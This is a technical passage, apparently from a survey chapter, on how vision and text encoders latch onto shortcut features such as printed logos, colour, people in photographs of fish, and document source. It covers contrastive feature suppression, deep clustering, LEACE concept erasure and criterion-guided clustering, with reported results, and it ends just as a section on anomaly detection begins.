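The CLIP ResNet-50 in the truck experiment dates from 2021, and later models seem to resist misleading text somewhat better. *SCAM* (2025) tested image-text models on scenes where misleading words had been placed. When both used vision transformers, SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, scored 75.8 and CLIP scored 69.0. Vision transformers also did better than ResNets, so the truck experiment used one of the more susceptible designs.

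Among the transformers, smaller patches generally made a model more susceptible, perhaps because they preserve enough detail to make small lettering legible. A larger model with smaller patches might therefore be less susceptible because of its size but more susceptible because of its patches. These results cover only the original SigLIP, so they do not establish how SigLIP 2, released in 2025, behaves.

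*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text in an image still shifts CLIP's representation towards the meaning of the words. This matters beyond CLIP because many current models that answer questions about pictures use a CLIP encoder.

### Removing the response to text

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing a small part of it, the feature maps in one early layer that responded most strongly to text. Each early layer of a ResNet produces a stack of these maps, which are grids that record where in the image a simple pattern occurs.

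| Maps removed | Original photographs | With a logo on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps brought accuracy on the logo images back to 85.0% without lowering it on the originals. Removing 20 maps also eliminated the logo's effect, but accuracy on both sets fell to 81.2%, a drop almost as large as the one the logo had caused.

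None of the tasks in the truck experiment requires reading, so the experiment cannot show how much the edit reduced the encoder's ability to read. Users often need that ability. The word "police" on the side of a van is good evidence that it is a police van, and someone searching an archive of posters needs an encoder that responds to printed words.

Lin and colleagues measured this loss for another repair, removing every picture with text from the training data. With 12 million training pairs, the filtering improved object recognition on ImageNet from 36.0% to 40.9% for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. For tasks that need reading, they used BLIP, an image-text model that can also write captions and answer questions, trained on three million pairs. One test was to find the picture that belongs to a caption. On COCO, a set of ordinary photographs, BLIP ranked the right picture first 48.9% of the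 time without filtering and 50.0% with it. On TextCaps, where the captions refer to text in the picture, filtering cut the figure from 56.3% to 31.8%.

Pruning might also make the model rely more on other shortcuts. Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that there is still no theory of when this happens. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the pruned CLIP only on the truck photographs with and without logos, so they could have missed an increased reliance on backgrounds, for example.

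Other repairs leave the encoder unchanged. Qraitem and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over ten crops of each picture, some of which miss the logo. They also tried detecting logos and blacking them out. Cropping generally worked better on ImageNet, but in some experiments the repaired accuracy was still significantly lower than the accuracy without logos.

Dreyer and colleagues changed only the downstream classifier. A linear classifier for skin images, built on a medical version of CLIP, had learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. Adding red to the test images cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%. They estimated the direction in which the tint shifts a representation, then trained a new classifier on representations moved by random amounts along that direction. Adding red lowered the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas by about 5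 points instead of 21.

Kauffmann and colleagues would rather fix the encoder once than have every team that uses it repeat such repairs for each new task. Their argument is strong when a feature is useless to everyone, as a scanner fault might be, but text is useful to some people. An encoder that ignores it helps someone sorting trucks but hinders someone searching for posters.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) lists both CLIP and SigLIP among the models that added text can mislead. It tries to avoid the choice between ignoring text and representing it by giving the encoder a written instruction along with the picture. An instruction to ignore text made the encoder more robust when a sticker named the wrong object, and a different instruction made it represent the written word instead.

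## How easy features suppress others in contrastive learning

SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored the logo on the garbage trucks, but in photographs of people holding fish, both responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. A likely cause is feature suppression, in which learning one feature hinders learning another. The formula for the loss shows how this can happen.

### The loss and its two parts

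SimCLR's loss has the name NT-Xent, short for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. It is a version of a loss that many papers call InfoNCE. For a view i whose partner is view j, the loss is

ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the network's output for view i, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The sum runs over every other view in the batch, including the partner. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner from the batch, so the loss is close to zero when the fraction is close to one. Training minimises the average loss over all views. SimCLR computes z by passing the representation through a small extra network, the projection head, which users discard after training.

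The temperature controls how much a difference in similarity affects the loss. If the partner has a similarity of 0.9 and another view has a similarity of 0.4, the partner's term is about 2.7 times as large at a temperature of 0.5, and about 22,000 times as large at 0.05. At low temperatures, only the views most similar to i have much influence on the loss.

Multiplying by τ splits the loss in two:

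τℓ(i) = −sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) + τ log Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)

The left-hand term, alignment, falls as the outputs for the two views become more alike. The right-hand term, distribution, falls as the outputs spread out, so that few views have close neighbours. A feature that both views share and most other images lack can lower both.

The form of the distribution term seems to matter little. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) compared five versions of the loss, some of which push outputs towards quite different distributions, such as a normal distribution or a uniform one over a cube. They trained an encoder with each version for 800 passes through ImageNet, using a three-layer projection head and a batch size of 1,024. Linear probes on the five encoders scored between 70.8% and 71.3%.

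### What ten shared bits are worth

Suppose a model has to find a view's partner among 1,024 candidates, one from each image in the batch. If it guesses at random, it gives each candidate a probability of 1/1,024, so its loss is ln 1,024, or about 6.93 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Now give each image a random tag of ten bits that both of its views carry. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tags, so on average about one other image in the batch has the same tag. An encoder that reads only the tag can give identical outputs to views with the same tag and very different outputs to the rest. If K other images share the tag, the model has to guess among 1 + K candidates, and its average loss is

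E[ln(1 + K)] ≤ ln(1 + E[K]) ≈ ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave. The encoder has removed at least nine-tenths of the loss without using anything in the picture, and learning about the picture could lower the loss by at most another 0.69. With 20 bits, there are over a million possible tags, and the remaining loss is at most about 0.001.

This calculation assumes a temperature so low that views with different tags add nothing to the sum. It also counts one view per image, whereas NT-Xent counts both views of every other image. Counting both views raises the loss from guessing to 7.62 and the limit for the tag reader to 1.10, but doesn't change the argument.

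A larger batch makes the tag less useful because more images share it. But each extra bit halves the number of images with the same tag, so the batch must double to compensate. Chen, Luo and Li tested the distribution term alone on images that contained only random bits. The term levelled off after a few bits, and they estimate that using 30 bits would take a batch of more than a billion images, which is more than most datasets contain.

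*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) demonstrates the effect with watermarks. When every picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had its own watermark in the top left corner, SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero, whereas it fell much more slowly without the watermarks. The garbage trucks differed because several carried the same logo, so the logo could not be used to distinguish those photographs. This is a second reason for SimCLR to ignore the logo, besides the crops that often left it out.

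### Digits, sizes and random channels

To measure suppression, Chen, Luo and Li built datasets in which they could control the easy feature. For one dataset, they overlaid copies of a handwritten MNIST digit at nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph. They varied the number of different digit images in the training set. A digit drawn from only a few images is little help in identifying which photograph a view came from, but one drawn from many can almost identify the photograph.

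As the number of digits grew, linear probes on SimCLR's representations became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the ImageNet classes. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. A network trained with ImageNet labels was about equally accurate however many digits there were, so the digits had not simply hidden the objects.

Each image in another dataset had two digits on an otherwise empty canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. Linear probes then classified single digits using the representations learned from these images. The table gives their accuracy on the small digit.

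| Width of the other digit in training | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit ended barely above that of an untrained network. Most of the drop came between widths of 50 and 60 pixels, so a moderate change in the data can determine whether the encoder learns a feature at all. Accuracy on the larger digit never fell below 97.7%.

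When Chen, Luo and Li placed up to eight digits of equal size on the canvas, SimCLR's accuracy stayed between 98.3% and 99.2%, so having several objects in a picture was not the problem. Random cropping probably helps explain why size matters, since two crops are more likely to share part of a large digit than part of a small one.

In the harshest test, Chen, Luo and Li added extra channels to the red, green and blue channels of each image, and filled each new channel with one bit of a random number. They did not apply the augmentations to these channels, so both views of an image carried the same bits. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the accuracy of linear probes fell quickly with only a few added bits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Changing the contrastive loss or batch size did not prevent this, nor did keeping a memory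 of earlier images to contrast with. A lower temperature helped slightly, but it also reduced accuracy when there were no extra bits.

Real nuisance features are rarely as simple as a number that no augmentation changes, and Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic. They also worked mainly with methods that push unmatched pairs apart. In preliminary runs, the random bits also suppressed other features in BYOL, a method that doesn't use unmatched pairs. They expected clustering-based methods to behave the same way but left testing this to later work.

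### A model that reconstructs its input

The extra bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder of the same size, which Chen, Luo and Li tested on MNIST. This kind of network compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Its loss includes the error in the rebuilt image, which probably explains the difference. The bits help it rebuild their own channels but carry no information about the digit's shape, so encoding that shape still reduces the loss.

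Reconstruction is not always the better choice, because a model that must rebuild everything also uses capacity on details nobody needs. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compares the two approaches theoretically and recommends reconstruction when the irrelevant parts of the data vary little and the user has little idea which augmentations would work. When the irrelevant parts vary a lot, as they commonly do in real data, it recommends matching the representations of different views. It also notes that models trained by reconstruction typically need further training before their features suit a downstream task.

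### Why a lower loss may not help

In an infinite batch, the encoder could not tell every image apart by the ten-bit tag alone, since infinitely many images would share each tag. Robinson, Sun and colleagues proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) that suppression can still occur with an infinite batch if the features are continuous. In their model, several independent features generate each image, and each feature is a point drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere. The encoder also outputs a point on a sphere. It suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value that feature takes.

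The proof shows that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses any given feature or separates all its values. For example, an encoder that outputs only colour gives both views of an image the same output, which minimises the alignment term. It also minimises the distribution term, because colours are evenly spread in this model. An encoder that outputs only shape reaches the same loss, so which feature the network learns depends on other things, such as its architecture and how training proceeds.

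To see whether this happens in practice, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising colour but worse at recognising shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs with added digits, those with a lower loss tended to recognise digits better and objects worse. These correlations do not prove that lowering the loss caused the damage, because the encoders' settings also differed. But they show that the loss is a poor guide to which of two encoders will recognise shapes better.

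### Harder comparisons and implicit feature modification

Giving an encoder harder comparisons can make it learn more. If all the images in a batch have the same colour, the encoder cannot use colour to identify an image's partner. Robinson and colleagues made comparisons harder by lowering the temperature and by choosing other images that the encoder represented similarly. Both changes improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

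They also proved why a strict version of this approach must have such a drawback. Suppose all the images within each comparison share one colour. To reach the lowest loss, the encoder must then spread its outputs for red images evenly over the whole sphere, and do the same for blue images. The two sets of outputs have the same distribution, so the encoder has suppressed colour.

The trade-off is milder in the two-digit experiment. With the larger digit at 60 pixels, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit from 24.9% to 88.5%, and lowered accuracy on the large one only from 99.1% to 98.2%. That gain is well worth the loss, but lowering the temperature had largely stopped helping by the time the larger digit reached 80 pixels.

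To avoid the trade, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. It changes the network's outputs during training instead of the images. Let v be the output for one view, v⁺ the output for its partner and vᵢ⁻ the output for a view of another image, all of length 1. The method makes the changes

v⁺ → v⁺ − εv and vᵢ⁻ → vᵢ⁻ + εv

where ε is a small number. This lowers the partner's similarity to v by ε and raises everyone else's by the same amount. With ε = 0.1, similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.8 and 0.3. Training then minimises the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after the change. The ordinary loss keeps the features already in use, while the modified one leaves a reason to find others.

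On Trifeature, the method improved accuracy on colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures Robinson and colleagues tried. The gains on real images were smaller. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on ε.

In a study of lung scans, the representation predicted breathing test results better, and the share of variance explained rose from 0.566 to 0.615 for one measure. Most scores for graded symptoms and lung damage changed by about a point or less, and a few were worse at some values of ε. The modified loss in effect requires the correct pair to be more similar than the incorrect pairs by a wider margin, so some of the gain may have come from harder training in general rather than from less suppression, which only the Trifeature results show directly.

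### Explanations and remedies from 2025 and 2026

*Whence the Voice?* (2026) extends this explanation to video with sound, studying a model that learns to locate sounds when two sources are present. The source that matches the sound better at the start of training dominates, and the model largely stops learning about the other. The paper treats this as a case of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to learn features with a strong signal first and neglect weaker ones. The model also has a masking step that makes the effect stronger than in ordinary contrastive learning.

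Many proposed remedies change the loss or the choice of comparison images. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) traces suppression to the distribution term and proposes a version of the loss based on unbalanced optimal transport, a more flexible way of matching one distribution to another. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), an audio paper, describes a 2024 method that takes comparison images from the same cluster, so that the model cannot identify the match from the features that define the cluster. The paper notes that such remedies treat the dataset as fixed, and argues that what an embedding learns depends less on the amount of data than on what distinguishes the items in it. The results with digits on ImageNet fit this view, since SimCLR became worse at recognising objects as the digits made photographs easier to tell apart.

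Stronger augmentation is the older remedy, but it can remove useful features along with the nuisance ones. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) explains that an encoder can learn reliably only from features that vary more than the augmentations do. In microscopy, stretching an image slightly can hide small differences in shape that matter to biologists.

The most recent proposal comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*. They treat each image as a class with two members, its two views, and apply a classical statistical measure of how well classes separate. Training minimises

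−log tr[(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Σ_B]

where Σ_W measures how much the outputs vary between views of the same image, Σ_B measures how much they vary between images, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The small term λI makes the inverse possible to compute.

In one run of a simulation with two informative coordinates and 16 noise coordinates, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 85.3% on this method's representations and 58.0% on SimCLR's, where guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues then trained encoders on pictures of white blood cells and tested them on telling one form of leukaemia from others in 24 patients. Their method classified 18 patients correctly, SimCLR 16 and the best of the other methods 17. A difference of one or two patients is too small to establish an advantage, and even a clear advantage would not show that less suppression caused it.

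Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their loss recovers a chosen number of features, those that best survive augmentation. A watermark present in every view therefore ranks above a fish that half the crops cut off. The guarantee helps when augmentation disturbs the nuisance features more than the wanted ones, but it doesn't stop the loss from recovering random bits that both views share exactly.

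### People in photographs of fish

ImageNet has 16 classes of fish, and in some of them many photographs show a person holding up the catch. Kauffmann and colleagues used these classes for an experiment like the one with trucks. They used BiLRP, which traces a similarity score back to pairs of places in two images, and found that all three encoders trained without class labels matched such photographs by the people in them. SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the body, and CLIP mostly to the face. A network trained with ImageNet's labels responded mainly to the fish.

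They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's representations to identify the fish. They used an automatic detector to find the photographs with people. If a class had more than ten such photographs, they reduced its weight so that it counted as ten, because otherwise the presence of a person would have been a clue to the class.

| Encoder | All photographs | With people, rebalanced | Without people |
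|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| Trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The preprint's main text compares the first two columns, between which SimCLR fell by 3.6 points, Barlow Twins by 7.5 and the network trained with labels by 2.0. The last column, which appears only in the supplement, weakens the case against SimCLR because SimCLR's accuracy was just as low without people as with them.

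All four encoders also scored lower on both subsets than on the full set. Dividing a set in two cannot cause this by itself, so the weighting must account for part of the drop. The rebalanced set is also small, with 16 classes counting as ten photographs at most, so SimCLR's fall corresponds to no more than about six photographs. Barlow Twins provides better evidence, because it scored 5.5 points lower with people than without, while the network trained with labels scored 2.3 points higher.

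People are especially common in the photographs of six of the classes (barracouta, coho, tench, sturgeon, gar and stingray). When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified a photograph with people in it, they chose one of these six classes more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the encoders represent fish so weakly that the classifier relies instead on the link between people and certain classes.

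The suppression is far from complete, however. SimCLR's classifier was right 78.4% of the time on photographs without people, compared with about 6% for random guessing among 16 classes. Some of SimCLR's accuracy may come from backgrounds such as reefs, but the encoder has probably learned a good deal about fish. The suppression is much milder than in the two-digit test, where the small digit almost disappeared from the representation.

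According to Kauffmann and colleagues, SimCLR and Barlow Twins respond to people because of random cropping. A person in the middle of the photograph is likely to appear in both crops, and a jacket or an arm is often enough to match them. The fish is smaller and may be missing from one crop, so an encoder that relied on it would sometimes fail to match the crops. The larger digit had the same advantage over the smaller one.

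Cropping cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP matches images with captions and still responded to faces. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that faces help to match an image with its text. Networks trained with labels usually see random crops as well, but training them to predict the label "tench" encourages them to use features of the fish. The preprint does not report training SimCLR or Barlow Twins with different crops, such as crops that always include the fish, which would test the cropping explanation directly.

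## Clustering algorithms that sort images by colour and documents by source

The classifiers in the fish experiment learned from labelled photographs, which let them make up for some of the encoders' weaknesses. A clustering algorithm has no labels to learn from, and its groups are the final result. If it groups images by colour, or texts by the publication they came from, the user may assume that this is the main pattern in the data.

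### Training an encoder on its own groups

k-means needs a representation in which distances are meaningful, and an encoder needs something to predict during training. Deep clustering uses each to supply the other. In DeepCluster, which Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, k-means divides the encoder's outputs into groups. The encoder then trains to predict each image's group as if it were a label. k-means regroups the new outputs, and the cycle repeats, usually for hundreds of passes through the data.

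The first grouping comes from an encoder with random weights, whose outputs already carry some information. A classifier trained on the outputs of a random AlexNet, an early image network, reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%. DeepCluster builds on this weak signal, which may reflect colour or texture more than objects.

A simple example shows how an early grouping can reinforce itself. Suppose an encoder's output for each image has two entries, ±1 for warm or cold colours and ±0.8 for round or angular shapes, and all four combinations are equally common. k-means aims to minimise the average squared distance to the group centres. With two groups, that distance is 0.64 if the images are divided by colour and 1 if they are divided by shape, so k-means divides them by colour. Training the encoder to predict these groups might enlarge the colour entry to ±2 but leave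 the shape entry unchanged, because shape doesn't help predict them. In the next round, dividing by colour still gives 0.64, but dividing by shape now gives 4.

DeepCluster rescales the outputs before k-means so that all directions vary equally, which should weaken this effect. Its successor, DeeperCluster, also rescales them but still formed groups by colour. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* for 96 million photographs from Flickr, and trained the encoder to predict each image's rotation as well as its group. They write that "clustering by color is a solution to our formulation", because colour gives groups of similar size that a network can easily predict. DeepCluster refills empty groups and draws training images evenly from all groups. These safeguards prevent all the images from ending up in one group,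 but they do not prevent grouping by colour.

### Removing colour from the input

Both methods avoid the problem by passing each image through Sobel filters, which measure how sharply brightness changes in the horizontal and vertical directions. The result shows edges but no colour. When DeepCluster trained on ordinary colour images, most filters in its first layer captured only colour, whereas with Sobel filtering they detected edges.

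For DeeperCluster, filtering raised the score on a PASCAL VOC classification task from 71.6 to 76.1. An encoder trained only to predict rotation gained much less, from 69.8 to 70.4. The comparison is imperfect because the rotation encoder trained on one million images instead of 20 million, but it suggests that colour harms learning more when an encoder trains on clusters it formed itself.

Other work disagrees about how much to remove from images. *Deep Image Clustering with Category-Style Representation* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10, greyscale images gave the best clusters, followed by Sobel-filtered images and then colour images. *Multi-Modal Deep Clustering* (2019) reports that Sobel filtering reduces performance on CIFAR-10 once the network also has to predict rotation. The suggested reason is that colour doesn't help predict rotation, so the network has to focus on the object, and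 colour then becomes a useful extra clue. DeeperCluster also predicted rotation but still benefited from the filter, so this explanation does not hold for every method and dataset.

A filter that removes colour can leave other nuisance features in place. Some filters in DeepCluster's later layers responded to blurred backgrounds. As DeeperCluster trained, its groups increasingly matched the photographer, camera and location, although it was not given this information. In one group, the most common device was a CanoScan scanner, and the images were drawings. These properties are hard to separate because one person tends to use one camera in a few places, and people scan drawings more often than landscapes.

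Agreement with object classes also rose during training for both methods. The loop can therefore strengthen useful features as well as nuisance ones, depending on what the early groups contain.

### Learning a representation before clustering

Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2020) argued in *SCAN* that methods which learn features and groups together can easily latch onto colour, texture or contrast, because the network knows nothing about objects when the first groups form. SCAN therefore trains a representation with SimCLR before any clustering. It finds each image's 20 nearest neighbours in that representation, and trains a network to put the image and its neighbours in the same group. If p(x) is the network's list of group probabilities for image x, training minimises

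−(1/N) Σₓ Σₙ log⟨p(x), p(n)⟩ + λ Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c

where N is the number of images, n runs over the neighbours of x, and p̄_c is the average probability of group c. The left-hand term is smallest when the network confidently assigns neighbours to the same group. The right-hand term keeps it from assigning every image to one group. In a final stage, the network trains on its own most confident assignments.

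The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, after matching each group to a class.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| k-means alone | 22.9% |
| DeepCluster | 37.4% |
| IIC, which groups an image with its altered copies | 61.7% |
| SimCLR, then k-means | 65.9% |
| SCAN before the final stage | 81.8% |
| SCAN after the final stage | 87.6% |
| Trained with labels | 93.8% |

Learning the representation first clearly helped, but the table cannot show how much of the gain came from avoiding colour, because the methods differ in many other ways. DeepCluster was designed to train encoders, and it did this best with 10,000 groups, ten times the number of classes in ImageNet. SCAN didn't need Sobel filters, but SimCLR's colour distortion already makes the encoder rely less on colour.

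SCAN's final stage is a feedback loop like DeepCluster's, and it can fail badly. When Van Gansbeke and colleagues used the same augmentations in the final stage as in the clustering stage, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 10.0%, the same as guessing. With stronger augmentations in the final stage, accuracy rose to 87.4%. Starting from a good representation therefore reduces the risk of failure but does not remove it.

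### Image clustering in 2026

Pretrained encoders have since made object clustering much easier. In *VLM4Cluster* (2026), a clustering benchmark for the era of image-text models, k-means scores 86.5% on CIFAR-10 and SCAN scores 97.0%. Averaged over five datasets, k-means scores 81.9% and CPP, the best of the specialised methods listed with it, scores 87.7%. Scores are lower on finer or less clear-cut classes. On dog breeds, for example, k-means scores 68.5% and the best of these methods scores 79.2%.

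*CLUBench* (2026) likewise finds that k-means on good pretrained representations often matches or beats specialised deep clustering. It cautions that some test sets, including the dog breeds, overlap in content with the encoders' training data. The scores also measure only agreement with object classes, so they do not show whether a method would find other groupings a user might want.

### Documents grouped by source

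Text representations can have the same problem. If a political scientist clusters senators' tweets together with summaries of congressional bills, some clusters may contain mostly tweets and others mostly bills, even where both discuss immigration. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to contrastive training, in which each batch often comes from a single source. If few training pairs match a tweet with a bill on the same subject, training does little to bring the representations of the two kinds of text closer together.

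To measure the effect, researchers used 3,211 documents, a mix of newspaper articles, bill summaries and US executive orders. People had sorted all of them into the same 21 policy topics, such as education. The researchers computed representations with ten text encoders and ran k-means with 21 groups, then removed information about the source and ran k-means again.

### Linear concept erasure, step by step

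Linear concept erasure removes the information that a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen property, here a document's source. Fan and colleagues used a version called LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. LEACE needs the representation and source of each document.

The procedure starts by estimating Σ_XC, the covariance between each entry of the representation and the source. Two sources, such as bills and newspaper articles, give one direction, which runs from the average article to the average bill, and three sources give two directions.

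The next step rescales the space with W = Σ_XX^(−1/2), where Σ_XX is the covariance of the representations, so that all directions vary equally and none are correlated. LEACE then projects out the source directions and undoes the rescaling. A single matrix does all of this:

P = I − W⁺(WΣ_XC)(WΣ_XC)⁺W

Here I is the identity matrix and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. The new representation is Px + b, where b keeps the overall average unchanged. This map changes the representations less than any other linear map that removes their covariance with the source.

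After erasure, bills and articles have the same average representation. Linear classifiers can't predict the source any better with the representations than without them, although non-linear ones might. k-means then groups the new representations.

The results below are for GIST-small, one of the stronger encoders. Purity is the share of documents whose topic is the most common one in their group. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely the groups match the topics, and is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match.

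| Sources | Purity before | Purity after | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | 0.380 | 0.549 | 0.171 | 0.328 |
| Orders and newspapers | 0.421 | 0.515 | 0.200 | 0.283 |
| Bills and orders | 0.422 | 0.513 | 0.191 | 0.275 |
| All three | 0.330 | 0.483 | 0.131 | 0.259 |

All ten encoders improved on every combination, though some barely did. E5-small's purity on orders and newspapers rose from 0.289 to 0.290. Even the best result for bills and newspapers left 45% of documents in groups where another topic was more common, so the source was not the only obstacle to grouping by topic.

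Language had a stronger effect. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's leading decisions have matching summaries in German, French and Italian, and Fan and colleagues tested whether a summary's nearest neighbour was the same case in another language. For German and Italian, the multilingual encoder E5-large found the right case 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% after. E5-large had evidently represented the cases' content well, but language had largely determined the distances between summaries. MiniLM, a small encoder not built for several languages, rose only from 0.3% to 2.3%, because erasure cannot add information the encoder never captured.

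### When topic and source are correlated

Making the average bill match the average article also removes any real difference in what the two sources discuss. Suppose each representation has a topic entry t (+1 for defence, −1 for education) and a source entry s (+1 for bills, −1 for articles). Half the documents are bills. Of the bills, 80% concern defence, and of the articles, 80% concern education. Erasure sets the source entry to zero and changes the topic entry to t − 0.6s:

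| Document | Topic entry before | Topic entry after |
|---|---|---|
| Defence bill | 1 | 0.4 |
| Defence article | 1 | 1.6 |
| Education bill | −1 | −1.6 |
| Education article | −1 | −0.4 |

A defence bill is now closer to an education article (0.8 away) than to a defence article (1.2 away). Running k-means with two groups would still separate the topics, but a search for documents similar to the defence bill would rank the education article above the defence article. If all the bills were about defence and all the articles were about education, erasure would remove the topic completely.

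Fan and colleagues assume in their derivation that topic and source are unrelated, and they acknowledge that erasure can distort topic information when the two are related. The Swiss summaries are a favourable test because they nearly meet this assumption, with the same cases appearing in every language. Newspapers and legislators may well write about different topics, so the results for bills and articles are a better guide to ordinary collections.

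To check for wider damage, the team applied the fitted erasers to unrelated legal and news texts, and search quality hardly changed. This shows that the removed directions matter little for other documents, but it does not measure how much topic information erasure removed from the original collection. Deleting the direction in which the representations vary most is a cruder method that needs no source labels. It helped less reliably and sharply reduced search quality on the unrelated legal texts.

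Erasure also requires a label for each document's source, so it cannot correct for variation that nobody recorded. It did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few articles. Fan and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which erasing language gave mixed results. That study matched short queries with documents, a task that may suit erasure less than matching documents with each other.

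### Several valid groupings of the same data

Someone who studies how newspapers and legislators write might want the groups that erasure breaks up. Even with a fixed set of labels, the right grouping can be unclear. On ImageNet, SCAN grouped different primates together, which counted as an error because the labels distinguish chimpanzees, baboons and langurs. Van Gansbeke and colleagues argue that these images have no single correct grouping.

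One response is to have the user state the criterion, as in the method from *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2023). The user gives a criterion in words, such as "mood", and the number of groups. The multimodal model LLaVA describes each image in terms of that criterion. The language model GPT-4 then gives each description a short label, merges the labels into the required number of group names, and uses the descriptions to assign each image to a group. If the result is unsatisfactory, the user rewrites the criterion and runs the method again.

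Kwon and colleagues grouped the 9,532 photographs of people in the Stanford 40 Action dataset in three ways, by action, by location and by mood. The dataset has action labels, and a person labelled 1,000 of the photographs by location and mood.

| Criterion | Classes | SCAN | With the criterion in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 40 | 39.7% | 77.4% |
| Location | 10 | 35.9% | 82.2% |
| Mood | 4 | 25.0% | 79.3% |

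SCAN's score for mood is what random guessing would give with four equally common classes. This does not show that SCAN is a poor clustering method, because SCAN cannot take a criterion into account, and LLaVA and GPT-4 were trained on far more data. When 1,000 generated pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes were clustered by object, SCAN scored 98.9% and the newer method 98.7%.

The number of groups also affects their meaning. When 700 photographs of people with seven kinds of musical instrument were clustered by "musical instrument", asking for seven groups produced one per instrument (96.4% accuracy), and asking for two produced brass and strings (97.7%). Clustering the same photographs by "location" separated indoor from outdoor scenes (91.4%).

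Later methods follow the same idea. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) starts from a single written query and repeatedly refines the grouping. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes multimodal models on about 280,000 small clustering exercises, each with a stated criterion, and reports better results than all its baselines on ImageNet and Stanford 40 Action. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *ESMC* that written descriptions can be too generic to cluster well, so they use a multimodal model's internal representations of words related to the criterion instead. The method in *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent* (2026) needs no training on the dataset and can work without a preset number of groups.

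A model may not follow the criterion it is given. Kwon and colleagues grouped 160 photographs of craftsmen, labourers, dancers and gardeners by occupation, with equal numbers of men and women in each job. The method tended to put male craftsmen with the labourers, and the gender gap in the craftsman group was 27.2%. Adding an instruction to ignore gender and focus on the activity reduced this gap to 4.4%, but the gap among gardeners fell only from 10.6% to 9.0%. The user also had to suspect that gender was affecting the groups before writing that instruction.

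## Noise in anomaly detection and in video prediction

Someone who clusters photographs can look through the groups and notice that colour or gender has shaped them. An anomaly detector returns only a score for each item, so a flaw in how it measures distance is harder to spot. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for such flaws using MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial products and materials. Detectors are trained on its images of flawless items and tested on images that include defective ones.

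### Two ways to score a product

D2Neighbors takes a soft minimum of the squared pixel distances between a new image x and N flawless training images u₁ to u_N:

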